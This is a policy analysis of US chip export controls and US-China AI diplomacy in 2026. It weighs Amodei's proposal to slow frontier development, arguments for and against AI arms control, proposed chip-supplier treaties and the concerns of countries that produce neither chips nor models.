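Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks a lead over China makes it possible to slow AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so that Beijing cannot use the slowdown to take the lead. These restrictions would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them.

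Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But if China doesn't slow down, the delay can't be longer than the lead:

longest useful delay = rival's arrival date − leader's arrival date at full speed

Suppose an American company could build a dangerous model in 12 months and a Chinese company could do it in 18. If the American company slows down, it can delay the danger by six months at most, because the Chinese company would then build the model first. A delay of one or two years requires an American lead of that length or slower Chinese development. President Trump put the American lead at a year or more in September, but Chan told Congress in April that it was only several months or more. The calculation may be slightly too pessimistic, since Chinese developers who learn from American models would presumably slow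 down a little too.

Chip controls might lengthen the lead over China, but Amodei also wants China's cooperation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes his plan for working with Beijing as four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The columnist complains that he never resolves the tension between the two aims, and cites a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one version, the leader would like to pause, but the other player would use the pause to overtake. The columnist says this changes if the player behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a reason to share evidence of accidents with Beijing, which the columnist says Amodei covers in one sentence, compared with three paragraphs on chips.

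### A weak bargaining chip

Chatham House doubts that either President Biden or President Trump has used the controls well. Trump dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and allowed H200 sales with a 25 per cent tariff, while Congress pushed for tighter rules. Chatham House worries mainly about allies, who cannot plan around a policy that keeps changing. The same problem would arise in talks with China, which has little reason to make a lasting promise in exchange for access that the next president could withdraw.

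The H200 has also proved a weak offer. After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the chip, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests in September. Beijing may want newer chips and the machines to make its own, or it may want Washington to drop a policy it regards as hostile, and permission to buy more H200s would achieve neither.

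Chinese officials and state media present American restrictions as an attempt to exclude China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Some of this is propaganda, but Amodei did propose a slowdown and chip controls in the same essay. Chinese officials who took his safety warnings seriously would still have to explain at home why they were helping a competitor stay ahead.

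### A promise Beijing would break

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States should not seek an agreement at all. They think China favours AI arms control because it is behind and wants to slow everyone else down. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. As a precedent, they cite German violations of the Versailles treaty, which other governments knew about but did not punish. They want Washington to deny China as much as possible, both by acting alone and by pressuring its allies.

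Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold over key AI inputs will weaken by half in five to ten years. After a five-year negotiation, half of that hold would remain at the faster rate and 71 per cent at the slower one. Both figures are higher than the third that remained after five years in the earlier example, where a country closed a fifth of its shortfall each year. If the estimates are right, there is time to negotiate a treaty, though Dodge and Hochberg would rather use that time to stay ahead. But the sources behind the estimates date from 2022 to 2024, and according to a footnote, Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing the estimates.

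Their warning about cheating is persuasive for promises that nobody can check, such as those about secret research. It is less persuasive if China receives its reward in stages. Suppose the United States agreed to release 500,000 chips in ten equal lots, each after a successful inspection. If inspectors caught China cheating after the third lot, it would keep 150,000 chips and lose the other 350,000. China might still wait for the last lot and then cheat, unless the United States kept adding lots of newer chips.

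Dodge and Hochberg have a better reply, based on the history of Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the equipment it supplied and the people it trained ended up in weapons programmes. Similarly, if China left an AI agreement, the chips it had already received would keep working, although they would soon be out of date.

### Turning a denial into a shared rule

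An export control aimed at one country sets no conditions for that country to meet. The American rules apply to companies because they are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. Nothing those companies or their government did about AI safety would entitle them to chips. Both proposed treaties would change this, in different ways.

| | American controls today | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues |
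|---|---|---|---|
| China's position | Target | Outside at first, with a way in | Founding member |
| How an outsider gets advanced chips | An American licence, if available | Passes the agency's checks | Joins and accepts monitoring |
| Limits on American developers | None | Regulation of the largest training runs | No run above 10^24 operations; inspectors at large sites |

For China to join an agreement, the same duties would have to apply to American companies, and China would need to know in advance which chips it would get for accepting which inspections. The United States would also have to accept a limit on how it used its own chips. The nuclear powers avoided an equivalent limit in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they were dealing mostly with countries that had no bomb. China already has advanced models and a chip industry, so it has less reason to accept such unequal terms.

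A limit on the exporter seems the hardest of these conditions to meet. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He sounded slightly more willing after Shenzhen. Frudd reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the rules destroyed trillions of dollars in value.

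Countries targeted by export controls have later joined supplier groups. Russia was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. But the Soviet Union had already collapsed, so the political conflict eased before the controls changed. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group once it had nuclear technology to sell. If Huawei begins to export good AI chips in large numbers, other chip suppliers may need China in their group, much as nuclear suppliers needed the Soviet Union when they met in London in 1975. Chinese self-sufficiency would then weaken US bargaining power but give China its own reason to limit who else could buy AI chips.

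### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

In September the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November. They also extended their trade truce by two months. Washington did not announce looser chip controls in return. By 16 November the channel was still not working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

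On 15 November, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. It is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025. The State Department named nine partners: Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains*, which relies on the Financial Times, lists eight, leaving out Singapore.

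The declaration has some features of a supplier club. The signatories plan a joint list of technologies to protect, according to Mint. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that they also intend to help enforce one another's rules. The text doesn't name China, but it mentions keeping sensitive technology from "hostile actors". The United States, Japan and South Korea, three of the five suppliers Belfield needs, have signed, and Mint reported that the Netherlands was expected to follow. One of the five proposed working groups covers AI security. But the declaration is closer to the Cold War embargo than to the NPT, because nothing reported about it would let an outside country qualify for chips by regulating its developers.

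China's foreign ministry replied on 16 November that nobody should form "exclusive groupings" in AI. Asked whether Beijing would raise the matter with Trump, the ministry's spokeswoman said only that the two sides were communicating about the meeting. The United States released its rule on remote access to chips the same day, and on 19 November the two presidents reached their understanding on human control of military AI.

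These events show that Beijing was willing to make a limited promise about AI within days of new American restrictions, so chip controls do not rule out every agreement. They do not show that the controls helped. Officials had been preparing the talks since September, and the understanding did not require China to give up chips or accept inspections. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024, while earlier controls were in force. An agreement that required China to open its data centres would be a much better test of the controls' effect.

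Washington does not seem to have used the rule to bargain. If it had wanted a concession, it could have held the rule back and offered in Shenzhen to drop it. Bessent said afterwards that the understanding had nothing to do with competition over AI. Domestic events may also have influenced the timing. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that Trump had just ordered a crackdown on suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips, the third time he had authorised such action that year.

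Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, before their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. According to Standart's *Преди срещата на Г-20! Кой отива при Тръмп* (2026), a Bulgarian commentary, Washington wants faster export licences for rare earths and the farm purchases that China promised, while Beijing wants relief from the limits on chips and AI. If Washington loosens the controls, it may do so in return for rare earths and soybean sales, which would leave it with less to offer for an agreement on AI.

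### Countries outside both camps

Most countries make neither advanced chips nor leading models, and they can lose access to them through decisions they have no part in. The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide, showed that this could happen to allies without warning. While both models were still unavailable, 35 countries signed an American-led declaration on AI opportunity (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026), so they evidently still wanted American technology. But Chatham House had warned in April that American allies should be careful about relying for their security on AI systems they didn't control, and the order made that warning more convincing.

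Even joining the American coalition doesn't guarantee access to advanced chips. The State Department lists Singapore as having signed the supply-chain declaration on 15 November. The next day, the new chip rule made it one of the five countries where advanced chips generally need a licence because of the risk of diversion. A government may want other suppliers if the United States asks it to help protect the supply chain and then treats it as a diversion risk.

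European leaders are already trying to depend less on the United States and China. At a conference in Paris in early December, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that eight large European companies promised joint projects, including computing centres by the chip-machine maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral. The same week, IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reported that France and the Netherlands strongly opposed the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress further restricting ASML's sales and servicing in China. The Netherlands is one of the five suppliers that Belfield's treaty needs, and forcing it to follow American policy could weaken the coalition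 that makes chip controls work.

Poorer countries complain more openly. Pakistan told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is also a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries. China presents the organisation as a way to share AI with developing countries, but it also gives China an audience for its case against the chip controls.

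Pakistan's complaint is close to the one that non-producing countries such as Turkey made about the proposed export ban on poison gas in 1925. Countries without frontier AI today are less worried about being able to retaliate than about development and protecting their computer networks. They also have an alternative that the non-producers lacked, because they can download Chinese open-weight models, though running the largest still takes a lot of chips. American restrictions may therefore push them towards China without making anyone safer.

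In 1925 the delegates overcame the objection by adopting a ban on use that applied equally to everyone. Amodei proposed a similar approach to the Security Council in September, starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Pakistan could accept that ban on the same terms as the United States and China, whether or not it could buy the chips it wanted.
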